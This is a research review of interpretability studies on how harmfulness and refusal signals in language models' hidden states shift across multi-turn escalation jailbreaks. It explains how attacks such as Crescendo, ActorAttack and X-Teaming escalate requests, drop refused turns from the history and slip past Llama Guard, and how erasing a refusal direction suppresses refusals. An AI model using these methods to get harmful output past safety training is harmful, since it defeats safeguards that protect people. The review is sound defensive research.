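# How harmfulness and refusal representations change turn by turn in gradual-escalation jailbreaks

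## Gradual-escalation attacks and how a model's internal state is read

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that turn one into a chat assistant train it further to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer despite that training. Many jailbreaks fit in a single message, but a gradual-escalation jailbreak, or escalation attack, takes several turns of conversation. The attacker opens with a mild question related to the forbidden subject, then makes requests that each go slightly further, until the model gives an answer it would have refused at the start. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, where a person who has agreed to something small becomes more likely to agree to something large.

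A transcript shows that the model complied, but not why. Since 2025, a few research groups have looked for the reason in the numbers a model computes as it processes the conversation.

### Why checking each message alone misses the attack

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 45 multi-turn attack methods, describe the attack as a loop between an attacker, a target model and a judge. For a single conversation the core of it is short:

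$$r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}$$

The target model $V$ generates its reply $r_t$ from the attacker's message $q_t$ and the history of earlier exchanges, $H_{t-1}$. The new exchange is then added to the history. A judge, usually another language model, scores the output against the attacker's goal. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a set threshold within the turn limit, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes.

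A filter that inspects one message at a time has access only to $q_t$, while the model also uses $H_{t-1}$ to answer it. A short follow-up that asks for more detail can be harmless or dangerous depending on what came before it. Li and colleagues call the filter's view turn-level observation, in contrast to session-level observation, where a monitor has the full dialogue. Safety training has a similar weakness. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that many safety mechanisms work best when the harmful intent is explicit and contained in one turn. A turn-level filter might still catch some single messages in escalation attacks, probably late ones, since Li and colleagues list some of the best-known of these attacks under both levels of observation.

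The arrangement of a conversation, beyond its length, affects whether a jailbreak succeeds, but how much depends on the model. Li and colleagues compared a direct request, the same request repeated with small changes of wording, and a gradual escalation. The success rates were 12%, 18% and 71% on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 34%, 37% and 96% on Meta's Llama-3. Repeating a request presumably leaves the model's refusals in the conversation history, though, so this comparison changes more than the order of topics. A further experiment held the number of turns fixed and varied only the preparatory questions, which were graded by malice. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded in 82% of cases when the questions rose in malice, 46% when they all stayed at a low level, and 48% when their order was random. On the older model Vicuna-7B, the rising order and the low-level questions both succeeded in 96% of cases.

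### Three families of attack

Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker starts with a general question about the subject and then moves in small steps, each building on the model's last reply. The attacker rarely needs to state the harmful goal, because each new message can refer back to material the model has already written. The researchers attribute the effect to a model's tendency to follow patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text it generated itself.

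They tested how much the build-up matters with a three-message sequence meant to elicit profanity, a mild goal, from Llama-2 70B. They measured compliance as the probability that the reply would open with "Sure". For the final request, this was 99.9% after the full sequence and 17.3% without the opening message. It dropped below 1%, even with the whole build-up in place, when the final message named its object explicitly instead of referring back to the model's previous reply. This is one goal on one model, but it shows that the last message may contain little of the attack.

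Russinovich and colleagues also automated the method. An attacking language model writes each question after processing the target's latest reply, and keeps a log of its earlier questions with summaries of the answers. When the target refuses, the program erases the refused question from the target's history, records the failure in the attacker's log, and tries another wording, up to ten times per run. Anyone who later examines a finished Crescendo conversation will therefore find few or none of the refusals, and the history that the target processes at the last turn mostly shows it complying. With ten runs per goal, the program succeeded at least once on 49 of 50 goals against GPT-4 and on all 50 against Google's Gemini-Pro, both models of that period. The average success rate over single runs was 56.2% for GPT-4 and 82.6% for Gemini-Pro.

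ActorAttack reaches a harmful goal indirectly, through "actors", which are people or things linked to that goal, such as a historical figure, a book or a social movement. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) described the method in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* and now call it ActorBreaker. They took the idea from Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, a sociological theory in which nothing exists apart from its network of relationships. The attacking model lists actors that create, carry out, spread, receive, facilitate or regulate the harmful content, then picks one and plans a chain of topics leading from it to the goal. It drafts the questions in advance by writing both sides of the conversation. During the real conversation, it can abandon an attempt if the target lacks information on the subject, or soften a question that the target refuses. These revisions are optional, and the drafted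 questions often work without them. Ren and colleagues report that their messages also got past Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta built to flag unsafe text.

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack that plans its strategy before the first message. A planning model writes several plans for each goal, each with an assumed persona, a setting and a route from neutral topics to the harmful one. An attacking model carries out a plan turn by turn, and a verifying model scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (full compliance). If the score holds steady or rises, the attack moves to the next phase of the plan. If it falls, another component rewrites the message and tries again. When a plan runs out before the score reaches 5, the planner extends it. Successful attacks took about four turns on average.

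In all three families, an attacking model writes the messages and usually adapts to the target's replies. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it writes each message during the conversation for Crescendo and X-Teaming, but for ActorAttack it plans the sequence first and revises it after replies. The success rates in the original papers are not a reliable way to rank the methods. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, Ren and colleagues report a 62% success rate for Crescendo against GPT-4o, while Rahman and colleagues report 46%. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks changed substantially once they fixed the number of turns and retries and used the same judge for every attack.

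### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

To process a conversation, a model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and special markers. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer revises the vector of every token. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state; in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, it has 4,096 numbers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the revision at layer $l$ for token $x_t$ as

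$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

The new hidden state is the old one plus the outputs of attention and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens, and in these models a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The MLP is a small network that processes each token's vector separately.

The last token of a fifth message can therefore carry information from the four earlier messages and the model's replies to them. The same fifth message produces a different hidden state after a different history. How much of the past a given token carries depends on what the model learned in training and has to be measured. Because of the one-way rule, a hidden state at the end of turn 3 reflects only turns 1 to 3, so readings at the end of successive turns form a time series of the conversation. Zhao and colleagues add,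 citing earlier work, that a hidden state also encodes plans about the tokens the model will produce, so a reading at the end of a request may already contain some information about the answer.

### The chat template

The model receives the conversation as one long sequence of tokens. A chat template divides this sequence into turns with a fixed pattern of special markers. Some markers open a turn and name the speaker, and another closes it. Each model family has its own template. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, and had to locate a different end-of-turn marker for each model. Gemma's template has no place for a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, so Gemma ran without the safety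 instructions that the other two models received.

The end-of-turn marker has no meaning of its own, but it comes after the whole request, so attention can gather the request's content there. Researchers often take one reading at the last token of the user's text and another at a marker after it. Zhao and colleagues use the last token that the template adds after the user's text, while Husieva and Alvarez use the end-of-turn marker. These are the same token only when the template puts nothing after that marker. All of these are request-side readings. A response-side reading uses the tokens of the model's answer instead. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) took response-side readings to study Crescendo in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*.

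### Directions, projections and cosines

No single number among the 4,096 is known to stand for harm. The usual way to look for a concept in hidden states is to compare two groups of examples. Take a set $D_{\text{harm}}$ of harmful requests and a set $D_{\text{safe}}$ of harmless ones, run each request through the model, record the hidden state $h(x)$ at the same layer and the same token position every time, average each group and subtract:

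$$v = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harm}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{safe}}} h(x)$$

The result $v$ is a difference of means that points from the average harmless request to the average harmful one, so it is called the harmfulness direction.

The subtraction captures every average difference between the groups. If the harmful requests mostly concern chemistry and the harmless ones cooking, $v$ will partly be a chemistry direction. To reduce this problem, Husieva and Alvarez use JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful goals with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so topic differences largely cancel. The same method can be used with other labels, such as whether an attack succeeded. Subtracting the average for failed attacks from the average for successful ones gives an outcome direction, which Husieva and Alvarez use as a stand-in for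 a refusal direction.

Once a direction exists, the projection measures how far a given hidden state $h$ extends along it:

$$\mathrm{proj}_v(h) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h \cdot v$ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of $v$. Cosine similarity divides by the length of $h$ as well, so that only the angle remains:

$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

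It runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction).

Suppose that hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that the harmful requests averaged (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1). The harmfulness direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), which has length 5. At the first turn of a conversation, the hidden state is (2, 1), and its projection onto this direction is (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2. At the fourth turn, the hidden state is (4, 2), and its projection is 4. To interpret these values, we also project the group averages, which gives 1.4 for the harmless requests and 6.4 for the harmful ones. The conversation therefore began close to the harmless average and moved about halfway to the harmful one. The cosine is 0.89 at both turns because the hidden state grew longer without changing its angle, so tracking only the cosine would miss this change.

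Researchers mostly use cosine similarity to compare two directions. If a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction had a cosine of 0, a hidden state could move any distance along one while its projection on the other did not change. Two directions drawn at random in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a value of 0.2, though a weak alignment, is well above what chance would give in that simple case.

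### Probes and separability

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a label, such as harmful or benign. The simplest kind projects the hidden state onto a direction by computing a weighted sum of its entries, then compares the result with a threshold. Others are small neural networks that can draw curved boundaries. An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it when deciding what to write. A high test score is also evidence only about cases that resemble the test examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes that classified tokens from unseen single-turn answers with more than 99% accuracy, but this does not show whether the boundary still means the same thing late in a long conversation.

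To express how well a projection or a probe's score separates two groups, papers report the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a plain meaning, leaving ties aside:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{harm}} > s_{\text{benign}})$$

AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one. If three harmful cases score 3, 4 and 6 and three benign cases score 1, 2 and 5, the harmful case scores higher in seven of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

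The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if every score, harmful and benign alike, fell by the same amount as conversations grew longer. But a probe whose threshold was set on single messages would start to classify harmful cases as benign. In the same model, harmful cases can therefore look more benign as a conversation grows and still be easy to tell from benign ones, so two papers that measure different things can seem to contradict each other when they do not.

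### What the measurements are meant to settle

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message in a Crescendo attack lacks explicit harmful context, so the model's hidden states stay in a benign region and do not trigger a refusal. On this view, the attack also evades circuit breakers, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's representations of harmful content so that generation breaks down, because the model never represents the content as harmful. By contrast, Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks do not work by suppressing the model's representation of harm. Their conclusion is easier to explain if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. Zhao and colleagues found evidence for this separation in single-message experiments, and also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal survives.

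A gradual-escalation attack could succeed because the model doesn't represent the requests as harmful, or because it does but still doesn't refuse. In the first case, the harmfulness reading should stay near its benign level even as the requests become dangerous. In the second, it should rise while the refusal reading stays low.

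## Harmfulness and refusal as two separate signals

### One direction that switches refusal on and off

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). They computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at every layer and every template token after the user's text. From these candidates, they kept one direction per model that suppressed refusals when erased, caused refusals when added, and otherwise changed the model's behavior as little as possible.

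To erase a direction, they subtracted from each hidden state $h$ the part that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot h)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length 1. For example, the direction (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state (4, 2) has a projection of 4 onto it. Erasure subtracts (2.4, 3.2) from the hidden state and leaves (1.6, −1.2), which has a projection of 0. Arditi and colleagues applied this erasure at every layer and every token.

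Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the direction lowered refusal rates, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B declined and said that yoga could be dangerous.

The added direction may have produced that reply by raising an internal signal for danger, which then led to a refusal. Or it may have triggered the refusal directly, and the model then generated a reason to go with it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger instead. Their method can't distinguish these possibilities because the models refused almost all the harmful requests and accepted the harmless ones, so the subtraction captures both differences at once. Separating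 harmfulness from refusal requires harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

### Readings at the end of the request and the end of the template

Zhao and colleagues built their study around these mismatched cases, using Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. They took readings at the last token of the user's request, $t_{\text{inst}}$, and at the last token of the chat template, $t_{\text{post-inst}}$. Only the second position can attend to the template's closing markers.

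When Zhao and colleagues deleted those markers from the prompt, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100.0% to 85.3% on Llama-2, from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama-3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2. They suggest the refusal signal may not form until the model processes the markers. But the models still refused most harmful requests without them, so some of the signal must exist earlier. Removing the usual ending also makes the prompt unfamiliar to the model, which might itself reduce refusals.

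They then tested what each token encodes. The harmless requests that models refuse came from XSTest, a collection of innocent questions with alarming words in them, such as how to "strangle" options, a finance term. Most of the harmful requests that models accept came from Sorry-Bench, a broader collection, because the models refused almost everything in the standard collections.

At each layer $l$ and each of the two tokens, Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted. They scored every mismatched request by which average it was closer to:

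$$s^l(h^l) = \cos\!\left(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{refused harmful}}\right) - \cos\!\left(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{accepted harmless}}\right)$$

A positive score puts the hidden state $h^l$ on the side of the refused harmful requests, and a negative score puts it on the side of the accepted harmless ones. If a token mainly encodes harmfulness, a harmful request should score positive even when the model accepts it. If the token mainly encodes refusal, the same request should score negative. The averages came out as follows:

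| Request | End of the request ($t_{\text{inst}}$) | End of the template ($t_{\text{post-inst}}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless, but refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The requests group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the template. The grouping by refusal appears in early layers on Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers on Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the two tokens before $t_{\text{inst}}$ and all the template tokens after it. Both kinds of mismatched request grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at $t_{\text{inst}}$.

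Vocabulary alone can't explain this result, because the same requests fall on opposite sides of the dividing line at the two tokens. But these are averages, and Zhao and colleagues say the conventional dividing line of zero may not be the right one. When they plotted individual requests on Llama-2, many, but not all, of the accepted harmful requests had a positive harmfulness score.

### Steering and the reply-inversion test

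To test whether the models use this information, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. They then added each direction to the hidden states of harmless requests, a technique called steering. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of these requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. On Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction.

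This experiment doesn't separate the two directions, since both can cause refusals. Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test does. After the user's request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Steering along the harmfulness direction should therefore change the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction should leave it at "No".

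On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests flipped answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results on Llama-3 were consistent with these, though the question was worded differently.

This is the best evidence that the two directions have different functions, but the comparison is uneven because Zhao and colleagues applied them to different sets of tokens. They applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they applied it to the whole input, including the template. They also had to choose the wording of the question for each model, because the models sometimes answered the original request instead.

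A fine-tuning experiment also suggests that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed.

### What single-message jailbreaks do to each signal

If the signals are separate, a jailbreak could work by lowering either one. Zhao and colleagues examined three kinds of single-message attack. The first adds an optimized string of near-nonsense to the request (an adversarial suffix), the second rewrites the request persuasively, and the third inserts it into a prewritten jailbreak template. The suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harmfulness score often stayed high. Persuasion sometimes made the harmfulness score negative too.

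The paper's detector averages the same score over layers and labels a request harmful when the average is above zero. How often the harmfulness signal survives a jailbreak can be calculated from its results. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that the detector still labeled harmful, and the last column gives the same figure for plain harmful requests that the model accepted without a jailbreak.

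| Model | Adversarial suffix | Persuasion | Jailbreak template | No jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2-Instruct-7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 54.6 |

The harmfulness signal is largely intact in suffix attacks on every model, but it is missing in a quarter to more than half of successful persuasion attacks. Escalation is probably closer to persuasion, since it also presents harmful material in ordinary, reasonable-sounding language. The single-message results therefore give no strong reason to expect the harmfulness signal to stay high throughout an escalation.

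Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found an even wider spread on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured projections for successful attacks of three types at layer 27, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are close to perpendicular:

- An attack that assigns the model an unrestricted persona left the harmfulness projection high and lowered the refusal projection.
- An attack that hides the request in code lowered both, to about the level of benign requests.
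- In a third attack, another language model rewrites the request until it succeeds. This pushed harmfulness below the benign level but *raised* refusal.

The last result is a problem for using the refusal projection to predict what the model will do. These attacks succeeded even though the projection was raised at the end of the prompt.

Chua and colleagues also measured the harmfulness signal during the answer. Once the model had started to write, the signal returned to the level of ordinary harmful answers for the persona and rewriting attacks, and to a moderate level for the code attack. The model may therefore represent a request as harmless when it begins its reply, but represent the reply as harmful a few words later.

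### Harm can be readable while the refusal is still undecided

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studies the split between harmfulness and refusal by layer depth, using versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that skip some layers for some tokens to save computation. Skipping layers weakens safety. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, the rate of harmful answers rose from 8.33% for the full model to 41.67% for FlexiDepth, a version that can skip layers 17 to 32.

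A separate probe was trained at each layer on the last input token. By layer 16, halfway through the model, the probe separated harmful from benign requests with an AUROC of 0.946. But the model did not always refuse requests that the probe classified as harmful. Of 200 harmful requests, 62 were classified as harmful at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer.

Li and Harris then changed one later layer at a time, either skipping a layer the model would have run or running one it would have skipped. In six cases, skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and in one case, running a missing layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. In another 170 cases, the model still refused. So changing a single later layer can reverse the outcome after harm is already readable, but it rarely does. The experiment also used models that skip some layers, whereas an ordinary model runs all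 of them.

In another example, they replaced the layer-16 hidden state at the last token of a benign request with the one from a closely matched harmful request. The reply opened like a refusal, then helped with the benign task. Replacing the state with a random vector of the same length did not have this effect. This is only one pair of requests, but it illustrates refusal changing while the task stays the same.

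A probe trained on the last input token can detect harm, even though that token normally belongs to the template, where Zhao and colleagues found grouping by refusal. The end of the template seems to hold both kinds of information, with refusal more prominent, so the two token positions do not strictly separate harmfulness from refusal.

### How well one direction captures refusal

Researchers have found refusal directions in models with quite different designs. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested transformers, state-space and recurrent models (which carry information forward without attention), and a hybrid. They aligned the hidden states of one model with those of another, transferred the refusal direction and erased it in the second model. Between transformers and state-space models, this raised the success of harmful requests about as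 much as erasing the second model's own direction. Erasing a random direction had much less effect. The transferred direction had a weaker effect on the recurrent model, RWKV-6.

Their work also supports the split in another way. The direction their harm detector uses detects harmful requests well, but amplifying it did not control refusal. A difference of means between harmful and harmless requests did control refusal, provided they computed it on what a layer adds to the hidden state and not on the accumulated total. But this difference of means has the same ambiguity as the one in Arditi and colleagues, because it also compares harmful requests with harmless ones.

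A cleaner comparison keeps harm constant. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a test on 70 harmful requests in which the first words of the reply were fixed in advance. With those words in place, the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29. The difference between the two groups' mean activations was distinct from the harm direction, with a cosine of only 0.06, but it predicted refusal poorly. At layer 12 it separated refusals from compliance with an AUROC of 0.648, about the same as the harm direction's 0.640. The best single direction at any layer or early reply token reached 0.727. A classifier using about 30 dimensions reached roughly 0.84, though that figure is likely too high because there were only 70 requests. No direction found at any layer or position could reliably steer the model's decision to refuse or comply.

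Other work from 2026 also complicates the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of capability, and found a different direction for each. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much. *Minionese* (2026) cites earlier work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions that can each control refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a repeat of the original erasure experiment still left 20% of harmful requests refused, down from 68%.

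These results fit together if a single direction strongly affects refusal but captures only part of what determines it. A large change along that direction can force or suppress a refusal. But when the model is close to the boundary between refusing and complying, as it presumably is late in an escalation attack, the decision may depend on many small components that a projection onto one direction misses.

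The low cosines between harmfulness and refusal directions, which Zhao and colleagues report as about 0.1 on Llama-2, should also be read with caution. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how hidden states vary in four models and found only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the template token just before the reply, compared with more than 30 at tokens inside the text. The content of a request and the decision about it are mostly readable at different tokens, so directions for the two tend to be nearly perpendicular however the model uses them. But two directions that both come from the narrow space at the template token can have a cosine of 0.4 or more by chance. Either kind of cosine is hard to interpret without a baseline, so the steering experiments should carry more weight.

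Reblitz-Richardson also found that the signals are connected. In Ai2's open model OLMo-3, swapping parts of the hidden state between matched requests showed that refusal responds to a single harm direction and to little of the model's wider moral content. Erasing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero and left the model's moral judgments almost unchanged. The harm signal therefore feeds into refusal in this model, and an attack can break that connection without removing the harm signal. In Llama, by contrast, refusal responded to moral content more broadly.

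### Two predictions for a conversation

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single messages. Husieva and Alvarez found that the harmfulness direction and the outcome direction were only weakly similar in multi-turn attacks, which suggests that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals there too.

If an escalation attack works by hiding the harm, the harmfulness reading at the end of the last message should be lower than for the same request sent on its own, even if it has risen since the mild opening. The refusal reading should also be low, since the model detects little harm.

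If the attack instead works by weakening the link between harm and refusal, the harmfulness reading should stay about as high as it is for the direct request, while the refusal reading, taken at the end of the template, should be lower than it is for the direct request.

A harmfulness reading could also be low because the direction used to measure it fits the request poorly. On Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of harm. For requests about hate, harassment and violence, subtracting that category's own direction changed the model's judgment in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for a direction averaged over all categories. Their detector also missed most of the harmful text in an unfamiliar test set on Qwen2 and Llama-3 until they added a few examples from the same categories. If a conversation moves over several turns into material unlike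 the reference examples, the reading could fall for the same reason, even if the model still represented the request as harmful.

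## How change from turn to turn is measured

Two studies, one by Bullwinkel and colleagues and one by Husieva and Alvarez, measured how a model's hidden states change over a multi-turn attack. They took hidden states from different tokens, gave the model different parts of the conversation, compared the hidden states with different reference examples and reported different statistics. Any of these choices can change the result.

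### Which tokens to read

Bullwinkel and colleagues read the answer. They give the model an input $p$ followed by a finished answer $r$, and keep the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one layer:

$$\mathcal{R}(p, r, \mathcal{M}, \ell) = \mathcal{M}^{(\ell)}(p \circ r)[T_r]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\ell$ is the layer, $p \circ r$ is the input joined to the answer, and $T_r$ is the set of positions the answer's tokens occupy. The answer stays the same while the input changes, so any difference in the hidden states must come from the input.

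The method also works for answers the model would not have written. In one condition, Bullwinkel and colleagues replace the whole attack with a single direct request, which the model normally refuses, and follow it with the harmful answer from the attack. The reading therefore describes how the model represents a given text in a given context, not how it decided to write that text.

Husieva and Alvarez take their measurements from the request, before the model answers. They measure harmfulness at the last token of the attacker's message, as Zhao and colleagues do, but they measure the attack's outcome at the end-of-turn marker. In the Llama-3 and Qwen2 templates, Zhao and colleagues measure refusal several tokens after this marker, at the end of the header that opens the assistant's turn.

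Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the hidden state at the end-of-turn marker contains nothing from the header that follows it. If part of the refusal signal forms while the model processes the header, Husieva and Alvarez's measurement misses it. Zhao and colleagues deleted the marker and the header together, so their experiment can't show whether this happens. A weak signal at the marker is therefore poor evidence that the model's refusal signal is weak.

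Husieva and Alvarez also seem inconsistent about which token they use to measure harmfulness. In their abstract, they place the rise in separability at the end-of-turn token, but in their methods section they assign harmfulness to the token before it. The methods section is more specific, so it is probably more reliable.

The studies also use different layers. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the last layer of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and layer 20 of its circuit-breaker version, where the fine-tuning inserted the circuit breakers. Husieva and Alvarez read eight layers spread through each model and mostly report the median result.

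### Which history the model receives

The most natural design is to take a reading after each message as the conversation proceeds. Husieva and Alvarez do this for the early, middle and late stages of an attack. But the latest message and the history behind it both change at every turn, so a rising harmfulness reading could just mean that the attacker's messages became more explicit.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use a truncation test instead. They take a finished attack of $n$ turns, fix the final answer $r_n$, and give the model only the last $k$ turns:

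$$x_k = p_m \circ r_m \circ \dots \circ p_n \circ r_n, \qquad m = n - k + 1$$

Here $m$ is the first turn that stays in the input. For a five-turn attack, $k = 1$ keeps only the fifth message and its answer. Setting $k = 2$ restores the fourth turn, and $k = 5$ restores the whole conversation. All readings are of the same final answer.

A graph of the results against $k$ is not a timeline of the attack. As $k$ increases, the opening question comes back last, and at $k = 2$ the model receives a conversation that begins in the middle, an input it never received during the attack. The test can show that earlier turns make the final answer look less harmful, as Bullwinkel and colleagues generally found, but not when in the attack the change occurred.

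The first step of the test, from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$, is also hard to interpret. The last message of a Crescendo attack often refers back to the model's previous reply, which is missing at $k = 1$. This step may therefore restore the subject of the conversation as well as some of the escalation.

Husieva and Alvarez vary the history in another way. At each turn, they prepare four versions of the input:

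| History | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full | Every message and reply so far, as separate turns |
| None | Only the current message |
| Neutral | Harmless filler turns, then the attacker's goal stated directly |
| Compressed | The whole conversation so far, joined into one user message |

Comparing the same message with its full history and with no history shows what the earlier turns add. This helps explain why a direction built from single prompts might fail in a conversation. Removing the history should change the reading if the direction fails because earlier turns alter the hidden state, but should make little difference if it fails because attack messages are worded differently from direct requests.

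The compressed version keeps the text but removes the turn boundaries, so comparing it with the full history tests whether those boundaries matter.

The same goal sent on its own, which Husieva and Alvarez include as a baseline, is a better comparison for the neutral version than the full history is. The neutral version and the full history differ in their final message as well as in the earlier ones. Comparing the neutral version with the baseline shows the effect of placing a request deep in a conversation when nothing before it is harmful.

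None of these versions puts the directly stated goal after the real attack history. That would be the cleanest test of whether an escalation hides harm, since only the history would differ from when the request is sent alone.

### Which direction to measure along

A projection only has meaning relative to the examples that define the direction. Husieva and Alvarez build four directions, each a difference between two group averages:

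| Direction | Groups compared | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt | Harmful and harmless goals, each sent alone | End of the message |
| Depth-matched | The same goals, each after harmless filler turns | End of the message |
| Final-turn | Last turns of attacks on harmful goals and of ordinary dialogues on harmless goals | End of the message |
| Outcome | Last turns of successful and failed attacks | End-of-turn marker |

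The single-prompt direction comes closest to measuring whether the model represents an attack the same way it represents a plainly harmful request. The depth-matched direction measures the same thing but accounts for changes that any long conversation would cause.

The final-turn direction suits attack conversations better, but it also captures anything else that distinguishes them from ordinary dialogue, such as the attacking model's style. It should also work best on late turns, because they resemble the final turns used to build it. Some of any rise in separability along this direction during an attack may therefore come from how the direction was built. A similar rise along the single-prompt direction would be stronger evidence that the harmfulness signal itself becomes clearer.

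The outcome direction needs the most care to interpret. A judge scores the final answer from 0 to 1, and Husieva and Alvarez count 0.5 or more as a success. This label covers the whole conversation, so an attack that the model refused at turn 3 but complied with at turn 8 counts as a success. A failed attack may end in a refusal or, presumably, in an answer too vague to score well. Husieva and Alvarez caution that the direction predicts the outcome and does not directly measure refusal. They subtract failures from successes, so if the direction does track refusal, a higher projection means less refusal.

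A fixed direction may also stop meaning the same thing as a conversation goes on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this at Google DeepMind, mainly with the company's Gemma 3 27B model. They wrote yes/no questions with known answers and supplied both "Yes" and "No" to each. They then trained a linear classifier to tell factual answers from false ones by the hidden state at the answer token. Their margin score adds up the differences over all questions $q_i$:

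$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the classifier's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer and $a_i^{-}$ is the false one. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when false answers do. Shifting both scores by the same amount does not change the margin.

In a first test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The margin turned negative on science questions that the classifier had not been trained on. A classifier for ethics questions also reversed. These classifiers may have tracked the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the factual or ethical one.

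The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the factuality classifier's training data, so that it could no longer rely on expected behavior in this setting. The classifier still reversed during a conversation about whether the model was conscious and another in which the model claimed to be a god. The reversal affected only questions related to the subject of the conversation, while margins for general questions stayed roughly the same.

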